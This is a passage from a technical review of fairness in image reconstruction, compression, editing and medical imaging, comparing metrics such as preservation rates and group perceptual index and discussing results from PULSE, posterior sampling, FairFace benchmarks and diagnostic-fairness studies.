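The correction works only if α and β are right for the pictures being audited. Teo and colleagues measured them on real photographs and found that they carried over well to their generated faces, but this may not hold elsewhere. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports that InsightFace, a face-analysis tool, recognised the gender of only 1 per cent of the "unhappy" Black women that Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated. In the invented example, suppose that the classifier's accuracy is 95 per cent for group a, as before, but 70 per cent for group b, while the auditor still assumes 80. The "corrected" rates are then 83 per cent for group a and 69 per cent for group b, though both should be 80.

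Teo and colleagues tested only attributes with two values. With seven racial categories, an auditor would need to estimate 42 error rates, one for each way the classifier can mistake one category for another. And because the classifier's accuracy is measured against human labels, even a perfect correction for its errors recovers only the labels people would have assigned.

Some comparisons are safer than others. If two programs have true preservation rates p and p′ for the same group, and the classifier is equally accurate on the output of both, the measured difference is

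m − m′ = (α + β − 1)(p − p′).

As long as the classifier does better than guessing, its errors shrink a difference between the programs but cannot create or reverse one. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) uses similar reasoning about generated faces. Its attractiveness classifier was wrong about 23 per cent of female faces and 9 per cent of male ones. That alone could not explain a gap of 13.9 percentage points between angry and neutral faces, because the classifier's errors would also have to differ between the two expressions. InsightFace's trouble with unhappy women shows that this can happen, so an auditor should check for it. Even so, labelled pictures provide better evidence for comparing how often two programs preserve the same group than for comparing how one program treats two groups.

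## Differences in quality within a group

A count of how many faces stay in their group doesn't measure the quality of the pictures. Ohayon and colleagues imagine a program that recognises every blurred dog as a dog and every blurred cat as a cat. It returns varied, realistic pictures of cats, but returns the same picture of one dog for every blurred dog.

All dogs come out as dogs and all cats as cats, so this program satisfies Representation Demographic Parity (RDP), which requires equal preservation rates. It also satisfies Proportional Representation (PR), because the outputs contain the right share of each species, and Conditional Proportional Representation (CPR), which requires the right shares for every degraded input. However, the program is useless for reconstructing images of dogs.

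The example depends on every degraded input revealing the species. Each input then comes from a dog with probability 1 or 0, so the program can match that probability without randomness. If the blur leaves some doubt, a program that picks the species at random, using the probabilities given the input, and then returns a stock picture of it still satisfies CPR. However, it usually gets the species right more often for the majority, which violates RDP. A stock picture can therefore pass all three tests most easily when the blur is mild.

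This program violates CPR if CPR must hold for every possible grouping, because only posterior sampling satisfies it for all of them. But a developer who checks only cats and dogs would find no violation.

### Comparing a group's originals with its reconstructions

Ohayon and colleagues propose to compare all of a group's real images with all of the reconstructions made from them. They start from an older measure of image quality, the perceptual index:

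PI = d(p, q).

Here p is the distribution of source images, q is the distribution of reconstructions, and d is a measure of the distance between two distributions. If PI is zero, nobody could tell a large set of originals from a large set of reconstructions.

The Group Perceptual Index (GPI) applies the same measure to one group:

GPI(a) = d(p(x | a), q(x | a)).

The second distribution covers every reconstruction made from group a's degraded inputs, including those that look like members of another group. A program achieves perceptual fairness if GPI is the same for all groups.

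The theory mostly uses the total variation distance, which can also be written as

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|, summed over all pictures x.

If a viewer sees one picture that is equally likely to be an original or a reconstruction, and guesses which it is as well as possible, the guess is right with probability ½ + TV/2. If there are 100 equally common pictures of dogs, including the stock picture, the same-dog program has a GPI of 0.99 for dogs, but its GPI for cats can be zero.

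GPI also distinguishes degrees of failure. Under RDP, a blank square and a face that falls just outside its group are equally wrong. Under GPI, the blank square is worse because it is much further from the distribution of real faces. Groups can overlap under GPI, since each is a distribution of images rather than a set with a fixed boundary.

But GPI does not measure whether a reconstruction resembles the individual in the original image. A program that replaced every dog with a random realistic dog and every cat with a random realistic cat would have a GPI of zero for both groups. Similarly, the family with the grandmother's photograph could get back a convincing portrait of someone else.

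### Group precision and group recall

Two other quantities measure different ways a group's reconstructions can go wrong. Group precision is the probability that a reconstruction from group a's inputs is a possible real image of that group. This is the preservation rate, so RDP requires group precision to be equal across groups. Group recall is the probability that a real image from group a is one the program could return for that group. In the example with 100 dogs, the same-dog program has a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 1 per cent.

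Ohayon and colleagues prove that with total variation distance,

group precision ≥ 1 − GPI(a) and group recall ≥ 1 − GPI(a).

The overlap between the distributions is the sum, over all pictures, of the smaller of the two probabilities p(x | a) and q(x | a), and it equals 1 − TV. Every picture that contributes to this sum is both a possible original and a possible reconstruction, so precision and recall are each at least as large as the overlap.

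Equal GPI therefore guarantees every group the same minimum preservation rate. If every group has a GPI of 0.2, that minimum is 80 per cent. Ohayon and colleagues call perceptual fairness a generalisation of RDP for this reason, but equal GPI doesn't guarantee equal preservation rates. Two groups with a GPI of 0.2 could have preservation rates of 100 and 80 per cent if the first keeps all its members but shows some kinds of face too often, and the second loses 20 per cent of its members but is otherwise accurate.

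### Why the smaller group has the larger distance

A program can always achieve a GPI of zero for one group by ignoring the input and returning random realistic pictures of that group. It cannot do so for two groups at once if blurring makes them harder to tell apart. The exact condition for groups a and b is that, for i = a and for i = b,

P(x* is possible in both groups | i) < P(y is possible in both groups | i).

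To see why, suppose that both GPIs are zero. Every reconstruction from group a's inputs must then be a possible image of group a, and likewise for b. An ambiguous input could come from either group, so its reconstruction must be possible in both. The share of a group's reconstructions that are possible in both groups is therefore at least the share of its inputs that are ambiguous. But a GPI of zero also requires this share to equal the share of the group's original images that are possible in both groups, which is smaller. No image shows an animal that is both a cat and a dog, so the share of such originals is zero, and any real chance of an ambiguous input means the two GPIs cannot both be zero.

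Another theorem concerns programs with a perfect overall output, meaning that the reconstructions as a whole have the same distribution as the sources. Let w(a) be group a's share of the sources. Adding up the groups gives

Σ w(a) p(x | a) = Σ w(a) q(x | a) for every picture x.

If there are only two groups, a and b, rearranging gives

w(a) [p(x | a) − q(x | a)] = −w(b) [p(x | b) − q(x | b)].

Any picture that is too rare among the reconstructions of one group must be too common among those of the other. Taking absolute values, summing over all pictures and halving gives

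w(a) GPI(a) = w(b) GPI(b).

GPI is therefore inversely proportional to group size. If two groups make up 80% and 20% of the data, the minority group's GPI is four times the majority's, unless both are zero.

With more groups, the differences can partly cancel, so the equation becomes an upper limit:

w(a) GPI(a) ≤ Σ w(b) GPI(b), summed over all groups b other than a.

If a program's overall output is perfect, all groups can have the same GPI above zero only if w(a) ≤ 1 − w(a) for every group a. This is impossible for a group with more than half the sources, so when there is a majority, the program cannot be perceptually fair unless it reproduces every group perfectly.

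The earlier example with 27 cats and 108 dogs shows what equality would cost. Suppose that each picture always blurs in the same way.

| Program | GPI for cats | GPI for dogs | Overall PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | 20/27 = 0.74 | 20/108 = 0.19 | 0 |
| Posterior sampling, reweighted to 50/50 | 12/27 = 0.44 | 48/108 = 0.44 | 36/135 = 0.27 |
| The same grey square for every input | 1 | 1 | 1 |

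Reweighting brings the two groups level, but it raises the distance for dogs and spoils the overall output.

Posterior sampling makes 20 errors in each direction, and these are the numerators in the first row. The equal counts satisfy Symmetric Pairwise Error (SPE), which requires that equal numbers of each group be reconstructed as the other. Both results show that the same amount of error has a larger effect on a smaller group.

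The connection is exact when groups do not overlap and the overall output is perfect. The cats in the output then come partly from cats and partly from dogs, and together they match the original cats, so cat inputs alone cannot produce too many of any cat picture. The reconstructions of cats differ from the original cats only by the cats that became dogs, so GPI equals the error rate. In this case, the theorem about majorities repeats the conflict between RDP and PR, including the dispute over whether to count people or compare rates. GPI adds something new when groups overlap or the overall output is imperfect. For example, the same-dog program satisfies SPE because it makes no errors between species, but its overall output contains far too many copies of one dog.

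Programs that don't reproduce the overall distribution can have the same bias. Ohayon and colleagues tested a case in which each "image" is a single number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the input is that number plus equally strong noise. The minority is the numbers that are 1 or higher, about 16 per cent of them. Posterior sampling reproduces the whole bell curve, so the minority's GPI is 5.3 times the majority's. An estimator that minimises the average squared error produces too narrow a range of numbers, and it also does much worse on the minority.

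### A test on four groups of faces

To test the idea on faces, Ohayon and colleagues needed groups whose original photographs were of similar quality. Standard collections have few pictures of some groups and often no labels for ethnicity, so the researchers used an image generator to make four versions of each portrait in a set of celebrity portraits: old and Asian, young and Asian, old and non-Asian, and young and non-Asian. The prompts asked for a person 120 or 20 years old. The researchers kept a portrait only if the FairFace classifier assigned all four versions to the intended groups, which left 1,356 faces in each group. "Old" meant 70 or over, and "Asian" meant East or Southeast Asian, so a South Asian face would have counted as non-Asian.

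They shrank the faces by factors of 4, 8, 16 and 32, with added noise levels of 0, 0.1 and 0.25. The largest factor reduces a 256 × 256 pixel face to 8 × 8. Four diffusion methods (DDNM+, DDRM, DPS and PiGDM) reconstructed faces at every size. Seven others, including GFPGAN, CodeFormer and RestoreFormer++, handled only factors of 4 and 8 because they failed completely on smaller inputs.

Total variation distance is impractical for real photographs because two finite collections may have no picture in common even when they show the same kinds of face. The experiment used Kernel Inception Distance (KID) instead. The FairFace classifier, a neural network, turned each picture into a list of numbers describing its features, and KID measured how far apart two collections of these lists were. The formulas for total variation do not apply to KID, so an 80/20 split need not produce a fourfold difference.

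Young non-Asian faces had the best preservation rate and the best KID. For most methods, old Asian and old non-Asian faces had similar preservation rates, which were close to zero at the most severe reduction, but KID was worse for old Asian faces in most experiments. Ohayon and colleagues also checked age and ethnicity separately. They found that the programs preserved age about equally in the two groups but preserved ethnicity better for non-Asian faces.

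The combined preservation rate hid this because a face had to keep both attributes to count as a success. Suppose a program keeps the age of 2 per cent of old people, whether Asian or not, and the ethnicity of 90 per cent of non-Asians and 40 per cent of Asians. If these outcomes are independent, it keeps both for 1.8 per cent of old non-Asians and 0.8 per cent of old Asians. The gap of 50 percentage points in ethnicity shrinks to 1 point in the combined rate.

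This is good evidence that distances between distributions can reveal a problem that a particular grouping hides. It is weaker evidence against preservation rates in general, because measuring them by ethnicity alone revealed the same problem. Testing the two attributes separately would have let RDP detect it.

In another experiment, RestoreFormer++ preserved the ethnicity of young Asian and young non-Asian faces about equally well. Ohayon and colleagues then altered the degraded inputs for the non-Asian group so that the reconstructed faces had more wrinkles and an age classifier would put them in its oldest category. Preservation rates for ethnicity did not reveal this attack, but KID did. An auditor using RDP would have had to include age as a sensitive attribute to detect it, and might not have thought to do so.

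The reconstructions also differed in variety. At a reduction factor of 16 without noise, every method had higher estimated group recall for young non-Asians than for young Asians. But the two groups scored similarly on measures that compare each reconstruction with its own source, including a standard measure of pixel accuracy.

Using artificial faces limits how far these results apply to real people. Turning a celebrity into an old Asian person may require larger changes than making the same celebrity old, which could explain some of the gap. The study also used FairFace to select the faces, label the reconstructions and provide the features for KID, so FairFace's errors could affect every stage.

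### Equal distances can still be unfair

The grey square in the table above is perfectly fair by this definition because it is equally bad for everyone. This levelling-down problem can also arise in practice. Vérine and colleagues want generators to reproduce each group about equally well. They tried to avoid levelling down with a method that repeatedly improves whichever group the model currently reproduces worst. They tested it on a face generator and measured recall, the share of a group's real variety that the generator covers. The gap in recall between men and women fell from 4.2 to 0.2 percentage points, but recall for the better-off group fell from 91.7 to 86.6 per cent.

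These numbers imply that the other group's recall also fell slightly, from about 87.5 per cent to below 87. Its precision may have improved in exchange. Vérine and colleagues describe such gains as a redistribution of errors. Anyone who reports a smaller gap should also report the score for each group.

The choice of neural network can also change the result. Ohayon and colleagues repeated the face test with features from two general-purpose networks, DINOv2 and CLIP, and found smaller gaps in mostly the same direction. With features from a third, Inception, old Asians sometimes appeared to do better than old non-Asians. The separate check on ethnicity suggests that the Inception result was wrong, but without such a check, an auditor would not know which result to trust. Ohayon and colleagues recommend features from a classifier trained on the relevant sensitive attributes, so someone still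 has to choose those attributes in advance.

Perceptual fairness is also not oblivious, meaning that it does not automatically hold for every possible grouping. Suppose half the dogs are poodles and half are spaniels, and a program turns every poodle into a random spaniel and every spaniel into a random poodle. Dogs as a whole have a GPI of 0 because the output contains the right mixture of dogs, but poodles and spaniels each have a GPI of 1, the worst possible value. If the program also reconstructs cats perfectly, it is perceptually fair to cats and dogs even though it turns every dog into the wrong breed.

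### Quality gaps in medical images

Researchers now use similar comparisons for synthetic medical images, which can supplement training data for diagnostic programs. These images have no original to recover, but the request specifies the disease and the patient's group, so researchers can compare each group's generated images with real ones.

*FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the image generator Stable Diffusion to this task. Training uses rare combinations of disease and group more often and adds a term meant to stop the majority from dominating. The method also uses doctors' judgments of which of two images better shows the requested condition. The paper measures quality with Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a relative of KID that compares the average and spread of the features in two collections. It calculates FID for each group and takes the variance of these scores,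 so a lower variance means more even quality.

| Images | Groups | Images in dataset | Variance with Stable Diffusion | Variance with FairGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | light, medium and dark skin | 2,150 | 862.2 | 317.3 |
| Chest X-rays | women and men | 14,222 | 11.8 | 4.0 |
| Brain MRI | under 75, and 75 or over | 1,234 | 16.5 | 2.0 |

Variance is in squared units, which makes the improvement look larger. For skin images, variance fell by 63 per cent, while the standard deviation fell by 39 per cent, from about 29 to 18. Overall FID also improved, by 10.1 per cent for skin, 13.0 per cent for chest X-rays and 3.0 per cent for MRI, so FairGen did not make the scores more equal by making the images worse overall.

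A low FID does not prove that an image shows the disease correctly. Li and colleagues therefore asked experts to compare generated images with real ones, using 20 pairs each for skin images, chest X-rays and MRI scans. The experts chose the generated image as the better match for the disease in 17 skin pairs, 11 chest pairs and 5 MRI pairs. Twenty pairs are too few to compare quality between groups, but the low MRI result is a reason for caution about the small variance reported for MRI. The chest X-rays provide some evidence of practical benefit. A standard diagnostic model scored 0.76 for women and 0.71 for men on a scale where 1 is perfect, and training with FairGen's images raised the score for men to 0.74.

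Li and colleagues also count it as a success that generated images of different skin tones no longer form separate clusters in a plot of their features. This is a poor test of fairness, for the same reason that independence is a poor test of reconstruction. They note that psoriasis often looks greyish or violet on dark skin and salmon pink on light skin. Accurate images should differ in this way, and a plot in which the groups mix may not show the difference.

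Small groups make FID less reliable. Dark skin accounts for 10.6 per cent of the skin images, or about 228 pictures across five diseases, and FID tends to be higher for smaller samples even when the generator is equally good. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) reports the same problem when it divides patients by sex, race and age together. Its method had the lowest FID in all 16 combinations with at least twenty chest X-rays, but it could not be clearly distinguished from its rivals in the sparser combinations. For X-rays, the paper used features from a network trained on medical images, which should be more relevant than Inception's.

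Group size also does not explain every difference in quality. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) examines generators trained with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training to limit what the model can reveal about any one picture. Compared with a generator trained without this protection, it finds that a group's share of the data only partly explains how much quality its images lose. It defines fairness as an equal loss for every group. This definition separates the effect of the privacy method from differences that already existed, but a generator can satisfy it and still produce worse images for some groups.

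## What tests of reconstruction systems found

Posterior sampling satisfies several of these definitions in theory, but real programs only approximate it. In 2021 Jalal and colleagues compared their own approximation with PULSE, the program that had turned a low-resolution photo of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. They mainly used pictures of cats and dogs, because the species of each animal is not in dispute. Tests on human faces followed, and later tests used medical scans, where a correct diagnosis matters more than a visible likeness.

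### Cats and dogs

Jalal and colleagues trained the image generator StyleGAN2 on three collections of cat and dog pictures, with 20, 50 and 80 per cent cats. PULSE and the posterior sampler used the same generators, so differences in their results come from how each program chooses among the possible images. The test pictures had the same mix as the training data, such as 125 cats and 500 dogs for the generator trained on 20 per cent cats. The researchers shrank each picture to four sizes and used a classifier to count how many animals were reconstructed as the wrong species.

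| Input size in pixels | PULSE: cats wrong (of 125) | PULSE: dogs wrong (of 500) | Posterior sampling: cats wrong | Posterior sampling: dogs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 113 | 58 | 102 | 106 |
| 2 × 2 | 104 | 44 | 97 | 81 |
| 4 × 4 | 110 | 25 | 94 | 110 |
| 8 × 8 | 101 | 10 | 70 | 59 |

At 8 × 8 pixels, PULSE preserved 19 per cent of the cats and 98 per cent of the dogs. Cats made up 20 per cent of the sources but only 5 per cent of the outputs. PULSE therefore violated Representation Demographic Parity (RDP, equal preservation rates across groups), Proportional Representation (PR, the same share of each group in the outputs as in the sources) and Symmetric Pairwise Error (SPE, equal numbers of errors in each direction).

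Posterior sampling came close to PR and SPE. Cats made up 18 per cent of its outputs. It reconstructed 70 cats as dogs and 59 dogs as cats, a difference that chance could easily explain. But it preserved only 44 per cent of the cats, compared with 88 per cent of the dogs, so it violated RDP by a wide margin. The theory predicts this gap when one group is four times as large as the other.

Equal numbers of errors show little about how well a program uses its input. A program that ignored the picture and returned a cat one time in five would get about 100 cats and 100 dogs wrong. At 4 × 4 pixels, posterior sampling did no better than that. PULSE also did little better than guessing at this size when its generator was trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs, so the sixteen pixels probably contain very little information about species. Even at 8 × 8, the sampler made 129 errors in total, compared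 with 125 for a program that always returned a dog.

The single-pixel test is informative because the right behaviour is known. If the pixel reveals almost nothing, Conditional Proportional Representation (CPR) requires a cat about 20 per cent of the time. Posterior sampling returned a cat 21 per cent of the time, and PULSE did so 11 per cent of the time. At the larger sizes, nobody knows the true probabilities for each input, so those results can support PR and SPE but cannot confirm CPR.

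The bias reversed when the generator was trained on images that were 80 per cent cats. At 8 × 8 pixels, PULSE preserved 499 of 500 cats and 2 of 125 dogs. Posterior sampling preserved 86 per cent of the cats and 25 per cent of the dogs.

When training and testing used equal numbers of cats and dogs, the two programs gave much more similar results. At 8 × 8, PULSE preserved 68 per cent of the cats and 64 per cent of the dogs, and posterior sampling preserved 76 and 71 per cent. Both roughly satisfied RDP, PR and SPE. This supports Yann LeCun's position in the argument about PULSE, since balancing the data removed most of the bias. But the search method still mattered when the input contained little information. From a single pixel, PULSE got 319 of 500 cats wrong and only 183 of 500 dogs, whereas posterior sampling got 245 and 261 wrong.

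Jalal and colleagues also trained generators on mixes of 10 to 90 per cent cats, in steps of ten, and tested them at 4 × 4 pixels. The sampler's errors were significantly unequal only for the 10 per cent generator. The researchers attributed this to chance, which is reasonable given the number of tests.

Another check used 200 pictures made by the generators as the sources. The generator trained on 20 per cent cats produced 60 cats in this sample, compared with the 40 or so expected from its training data. A test set that matches the training data may therefore not match the distribution the generator has learned, which is what the reconstruction uses as its prior.

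### Digits and children with glasses

The same study tested posterior sampling on 500 handwritten digits in six groups, one for each digit from 0 to 4 and one for digits from 5 to 9. The errors were roughly symmetric. For example, 12 fours became digits of 5 or more, and 14 changed the other way. No group's size changed by more than six. But the preservation rate varied from 73 per cent for threes to 91 per cent for ones, so a program can again come close to PR while falling well short of RDP.

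Jalal and colleagues grouped 500 portraits by age (child or adult) and by whether the person wore glasses. The sampler reconstructed ten children without glasses as adults without glasses, and ten adults without glasses as children without glasses. Only ten portraits showed children with glasses, and the sampler kept five of them in that group, compared with 94 per cent of adults without glasses. Ten faces are too few for a reliable rate, though one would expect a low rate in the smallest group.

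The study did not count errors by race, even though the controversy was about race. It showed a handful of reconstructed faces, including Obama's, in which posterior sampling kept the person's features better than PULSE did. But the two programs used different image generators for these faces, so the pictures can't show how much of the improvement came from sampling and how much from the new generator.

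### FairFace and UnfairFace

Laszkiewicz and colleagues added the missing test of race in 2024. They trained five methods on FairFace, which has about 87,000 training photographs spread fairly evenly over seven racial categories. They then retrained the methods on UnfairFace, a subset that imitates the racial mix of a popular collection of celebrity photographs. More than 80 per cent of the subset's roughly 20,000 faces are labelled "White", and only 0.05 per cent, or about ten, are labelled Southeast Asian.

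Two of the methods were PULSE and the posterior sampler of Jalal and colleagues. Pixel2Style2Pixel (pSp) trains a network to map the small image directly to a point in a face generator's latent space, and fair-pSp adds several steps meant to protect smaller groups, such as showing their faces more often in training. DDRM is a diffusion method that also tries to sample from the posterior but needs only about 20 steps. Each method enlarged 1,400 faces, 200 from each category, from 16 × 16 to 128 × 128 pixels.

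To score fairness, the benchmark turns each result into seven shares, p₁ to p₇, that add up to 1. For PR, these are the categories' shares of the outputs. For RDP, each share is a category's preservation rate divided by the sum of all seven rates. The score is

7 × Σ (pⱼ − 1/7)².

The measure is 0 if all the shares are equal and 6 if one category has everything. In the table below, the first number in each cell is for training on UnfairFace and the second is for training on FairFace.

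| Method | Race preserved | RDP score | PR score | Score for uninformative inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 35%, 41% | 0.34, 0.12 | 0.86, 0.21 | 5.67, 2.43 |
| pSp | 44%, 63% | 0.24, 0.04 | 0.71, 0.13 | not tested |
| fair-pSp | 54%, 70% | 0.16, 0.03 | 0.53, 0.07 | not tested |
| Posterior sampling | 67%, 69% | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.11, 0.07 | 2.85, 0.24 |
| DDRM | 32%, 64% | 0.70, 0.05 | 1.49, 0.04 | 5.20, 0.08 |

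DDRM's scores changed the most with the training set. It had the worst RDP and PR scores of the five methods when trained on UnfairFace, but the best PR score and close to the best RDP score when trained on FairFace. Posterior sampling's scores barely changed, although its pictures tended to be blurry. Statistical tests rejected exact equality for every method and both training sets. With 1,400 faces, such tests can detect fairly small differences, so the size of each score is more useful than the test result.

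The UnfairFace training set is less balanced than FairFace and has less than a quarter as many photographs. Some of the damage to smaller groups may therefore come from having few examples rather than from being outnumbered. The benchmark would need a balanced training set of 20,000 faces to separate the two effects.

Racial categories don't capture some failures. The methods had trouble with bindis and headscarves, and headscarves stayed blurry even after training on FairFace. A reconstruction can lose a woman's headscarf without changing her racial label, and the headscarf may matter more to her.

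### A slip in the RDP score

The benchmark defines its RDP score through preservation rates, but the formula it gives for estimating the score uses error rates instead. The two versions agree about whether a method is perfectly fair, but can disagree greatly about how unfair it is. For either version, the score equals

variance of the rates / (average rate)².

Calculating the score from error rates instead of success rates changes the average but not the variance. For two groups with preservation rates of 90 and 80 per cent, the score is 0.0035 using those rates and 0.11 using the error rates of 10 and 20 per cent, about 32 times as large. Using error rates also makes a highly accurate method look worse, because the same gap between groups is large compared with a low average error rate.

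The published shares nevertheless seem to be calculated from success rates. For DDRM trained on UnfairFace, the largest gap between any share and 1/7 is 0.27, so one category must have a share of about 0.41. DDRM got the race wrong for 68 per cent of faces, so the seven error rates add up to 7 × 0.68 = 4.76. If the shares came from errors, that category would have an error rate of 0.41 × 4.76, or almost 200 per cent, which is impossible. The success rates add up to 7 × 0.32 = 2.24, which gives the category a plausible success rate of about 92 per cent.

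This was presumably the white category, since every method reconstructed white faces well after training on UnfairFace. The other six categories then had an average preservation rate of about 22 per cent. These two rates describe DDRM's results better than a score of 0.70 does, and they don't depend on which formula the reader assumes.

### Equal shares or the prior

The last column of the table gives the results for uninformative conditional proportional representation (UCPR), which requires equal shares for every race when the inputs contain no information about race. For the same inputs, CPR requires the shares to match those in the prior. If a program is trained on UnfairFace and judged by its training data, CPR requires it to produce a white face more than 80 per cent of the time, while UCPR requires 14 per cent.

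A perfect sampler would therefore do badly on this test. If it returned white faces for 80 per cent of uninformative inputs and divided the rest evenly, its score would be

7 × [(0.8 − 1/7)² + 6 × (0.2/6 − 1/7)²] = 3.5.

Posterior sampling scored 2.85, better than perfect sampling would have scored. The largest gaps reported in the benchmark imply that white faces made up about 71 per cent of posterior sampling's outputs, 94 per cent of DDRM's and 97 per cent of PULSE's. DDRM and PULSE thus overrepresented white faces even relative to the training data, and neither CPR nor UCPR permits this.

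CPR and UCPR agree when the training data are balanced. In the test with balanced data, DDRM came closest to equal shares, with a score of 0.08, although both it and posterior sampling returned too few Black faces. PULSE still failed, returning no white faces and almost only Southeast Asian or Latino ones. As in the example of cats and dogs reduced to a single pixel, balanced training data did not make PULSE's output balanced.

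It is doubtful that the inputs were uninformative. Laszkiewicz and colleagues averaged the test faces in each of seven categories, shrank each average to 4 × 4 pixels, and had each method enlarge each image 100 times. An average of Black faces is likely to be darker than an average of white faces, so the pixels may contain a clue about skin colour. A method that used this clue could justifiably return different races for different inputs. The score would not penalise this as long as the races balanced out over all seven images, but it also would not reveal a method that returned one race for each image for no good reason.

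The main test has a similar problem, because every category makes up one seventh of the sources. If a Black face is three times as likely as a white one to produce a given input, and the training set has 16 white faces for each Black one, a sampler faithful to that training set would return a white face 16 times out of 19. On a balanced test set this would usually be wrong, and both the RDP and PR scores would penalize the sampler for following its training data.

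That is a reasonable test of what happens when developers train on one population and serve another, which is common, but a poor test of whether a program samples correctly. Posterior sampling and DDRM both aim to sample from the posterior and learned from the same photographs, yet posterior sampling preserved race for 67 per cent of faces and DDRM for 32 per cent. Unless small differences in their assumptions about noise matter a great deal, at least one of them must be far from the true posterior. Posterior sampling's resistance to the biased training set may be useful, but it does not show that the method works for the reason its inventors gave.

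### Later tests of compression and editing

The five methods date from 2020 to 2022, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Ohayon and colleagues tested more diffusion methods in 2024 and found similar preservation rates for old Asian and old non-Asian faces, but a larger distance between real and reconstructed faces for the old Asian group. Some of the most informative tests since then concern two related tasks, compression and editing.

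In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied programs that compress a face image into very little data and then rebuild it. A compression program has access to the original image and learns which details to keep, whereas a program that enlarges a blurred photograph has only the blurred version. The team trained nine models on 64 × 64 pixel faces and checked six features, including skin type and eye shape, in African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. At the lowest settings, the models stored a face in roughly ten bytes.

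All nine models had trouble preserving the skin type of African faces when images had to be stored in little space. The three diffusion models did worst, and the only model trained with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network is trained to detect fakes, did best. For eye shape, the diffusion models showed the least bias and the GAN model the most. A developer could therefore present either kind of model as fairer by choosing which feature to report. Standard measures of pixel accuracy showed almost no difference between racial groups for any feature.

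Balanced training data gave mixed results. One racially balanced collection reduced the bias at moderate compression, but FairFace did not, and sometimes made it worse. One model was still biased when trained only on African faces. In a related collection, 58 per cent of African faces have the second-darkest of six skin types and 39 per cent the darkest, so the model's output may have been skewed towards the more common type. Training only on the darkest type improved the results. The choice of groups matters here too, because a dataset balanced by race can still be imbalanced within each race.

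Qiu and colleagues also asked people to label skin type in original and compressed pictures. Compression reduced people's accuracy in recognising the original skin type of African faces by 32 per cent, so the lightening was not just a classifier error. But the classifier's accuracy fell further. When the researchers blurred original photographs without compressing them, the classifier mistook more than 30 per cent of the African faces with the darkest skin type for a much lighter type. Similar mistakes could affect the UnfairFace results, because a classifier judged the race of every output, and DDRM and posterior sampling produced blurrier pictures than the other methods.

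*Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) notes that its own learned program slightly shifted the tone of darker skin when it compressed faces to 1,024 bytes. Its examples cannot show how the darkest skin fares, because one of the collections it used had no well-lit picture for the two darkest tones on a ten-point scale. Many of that collection's labels for other tones contradicted the photographs.

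An editing program receives a clear photograph, so a poor input cannot explain a change in the person's race. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent programs, FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, on 84 portraits from FairFace, with equal numbers of each race, sex and age group. Each program edited each portrait according to 20 instructions, such as to show the person as a doctor or a wheelchair user, which made 5,040 edited pictures in total. None of the instructions called for a change of race, sex or skin tone.

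Two AI models that interpret images were used to check the edited pictures. They detected lighter skin in 62 to 71 per cent of the pictures, depending on the editing program. The rate was 72 to 75 per cent for Indian and Black people and 44 per cent for white people. They also detected a change of race in 14 per cent of the pictures of Indian people and 1 per cent of those of white people.

Human judges saw the same pattern but a weaker effect. On a scale where 3 meant no change in skin tone and higher numbers meant lighter skin, they gave the three programs average scores of about 3.2, while the AI judges gave the same pictures between 3.5 and 3.6. There were only 12 original portraits for each race, so the percentages may not hold for everyone who might use the programs.

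Describing the person's features in the instruction reduced changes to their race. With FLUX.2-dev, which had changed people's race the most, the average race-change score fell by 1.48 points on a five-point scale for Black people and by 0.06 for white people. The program could evidently draw the original features but did not reliably keep them unless the user described them, which white users rarely needed to do.

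### Scans and diagnoses

Doctors use reconstruction to get clear images from lower-dose X-rays and faster MRI scans. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 80 devices that do this. The concern is that the program might remove or invent signs of disease more often in one group than in another. A patient has little reason to care whether the reconstructed lungs look male or female.

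The classifier criteria apply here too, because the correct answer is the disease, not the sensitive attribute. Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, used equalized odds, which compares error rates among people with the same true condition. They added realistic noise to chest X-rays and left out part of the data from brain MRI scans. A U-Net (a standard neural network), a GAN and a diffusion model then reconstructed the images. The researchers applied diagnostic models trained on the original images to the reconstructions.

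The X-rays came from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 images from 65,240 patients, and the diagnostic model looked for 12 conditions. The MRI collection had 501 scans of patients with brain tumours. Separate models identified the type and grade of the tumour and outlined it on the scan.

Pixel accuracy was a poor guide to diagnostic accuracy. As the noise increased, a standard measure of pixel accuracy fell by 26 per cent for MRI and 9 per cent for X-rays. But the quality of the tumour outlines varied by no more than about 3 per cent, and average diagnostic performance on X-rays by 1 per cent. Performance fell slightly more on harder diagnoses such as lung lesions, where the score dropped from 0.79 to 0.77 (1 is perfect).

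The diagnostic models' error rates already differed between patient groups before any reconstruction. Across the classification tasks, the largest difference averaged 5 percentage points between the sexes, 17 between older and younger patients, and 7 between races. Wohlrapp and colleagues measured these gaps again at the middle noise level to see what reconstruction added.

The median change in the gap between the sexes, over all tasks and programs, was an increase of 24 per cent, which would add only 1.2 percentage points to a gap of 5. The X-ray tests included 36 comparisons for each attribute, one for each combination of condition and program.

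| Attribute | Significant changes (of 36) | Gap grew | Gap shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Age | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Race | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If reconstruction had no effect, about two in 36 results would be significant by chance. The results for sex and age are therefore unlikely to be noise, although comparisons that share patients are not independent. Some changes were as large as 5 percentage points, which would affect many people if a hospital system used the program on everyone.

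The lack of significant changes for race is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because some racial groups were so small that the estimates were very uncertain. Another analysis that left those groups out found some significant changes. The MRI tests found no significant changes for sex or age, but only about 100 scans were available for testing, and the data did not include race.

A smaller gap between age groups does not necessarily mean that anyone received a better diagnosis, because a gap in missed tumours can also shrink when the system misses more tumours in the group it had served better.

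The diffusion model and the GAN changed the gaps less than the U-Net did. The typical size of a change, in either direction, was 11.5 per cent for the diffusion model, 11.8 for the GAN and 14.6 for the U-Net. This is some evidence that programs designed to generate realistic detail need not be the most biased, though the differences are small.
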